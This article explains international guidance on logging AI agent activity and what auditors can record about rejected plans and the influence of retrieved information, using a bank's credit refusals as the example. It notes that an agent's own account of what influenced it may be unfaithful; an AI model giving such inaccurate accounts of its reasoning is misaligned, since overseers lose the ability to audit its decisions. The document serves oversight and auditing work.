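More than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on guidance that came out of a May 2026 international meeting in Singapore on AI safety priorities. Under this guidance, agent developers should log inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs and outcomes. They should also keep reasoning traces that cover how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected, and "the influence of retrieved information on decisions".

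Software can record inputs, calls and outputs as they occur, but rejected plans are harder to record. Alnasir points out that a record that one task followed another does not explain why the system chose that task over an alternative. The control layer in *Brain API* can log the alternatives because it chooses by written rules, although its rule language could express only 28 of 49 policies from a real collection. A language model's log can include only the alternatives that the model happened to write down.

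The influence of retrieved information is not an event at all, so software can't simply record it. A developer could log one of three substitutes:

- **The agent's own account**, such as a sentence in the trace that says it relied on the credit report. This costs nothing extra and may be unfaithful.
- **An attribution score.** At 70 seconds per trace, scoring the final recommendation in 10,000 refusals a year with Tokengeist and ContextCite would take about 194 hours on one graphics processor. A bank can easily afford that, at least with a small model. The score would still need a note of which model calculated it, because it may not be the one that made the decision.
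- **The result of a rerun**, such as the finding that correcting the credit report lowers the refusal rate from 70% to 40%. This is the only one of the three that measures influence directly, and somebody has to choose the correction before running the test.

The guidance lists influence among the contents of the reasoning trace, so many developers will probably log the agent's own account of what influenced it and treat the requirement as met. Current methods can reveal more about a disputed decision if the bank has kept the records needed to rerun it. For an agent, these are the full context at every step, each summary and the text it replaced, and each tool's reply, so that the auditor can restart the run at the step where the error began.
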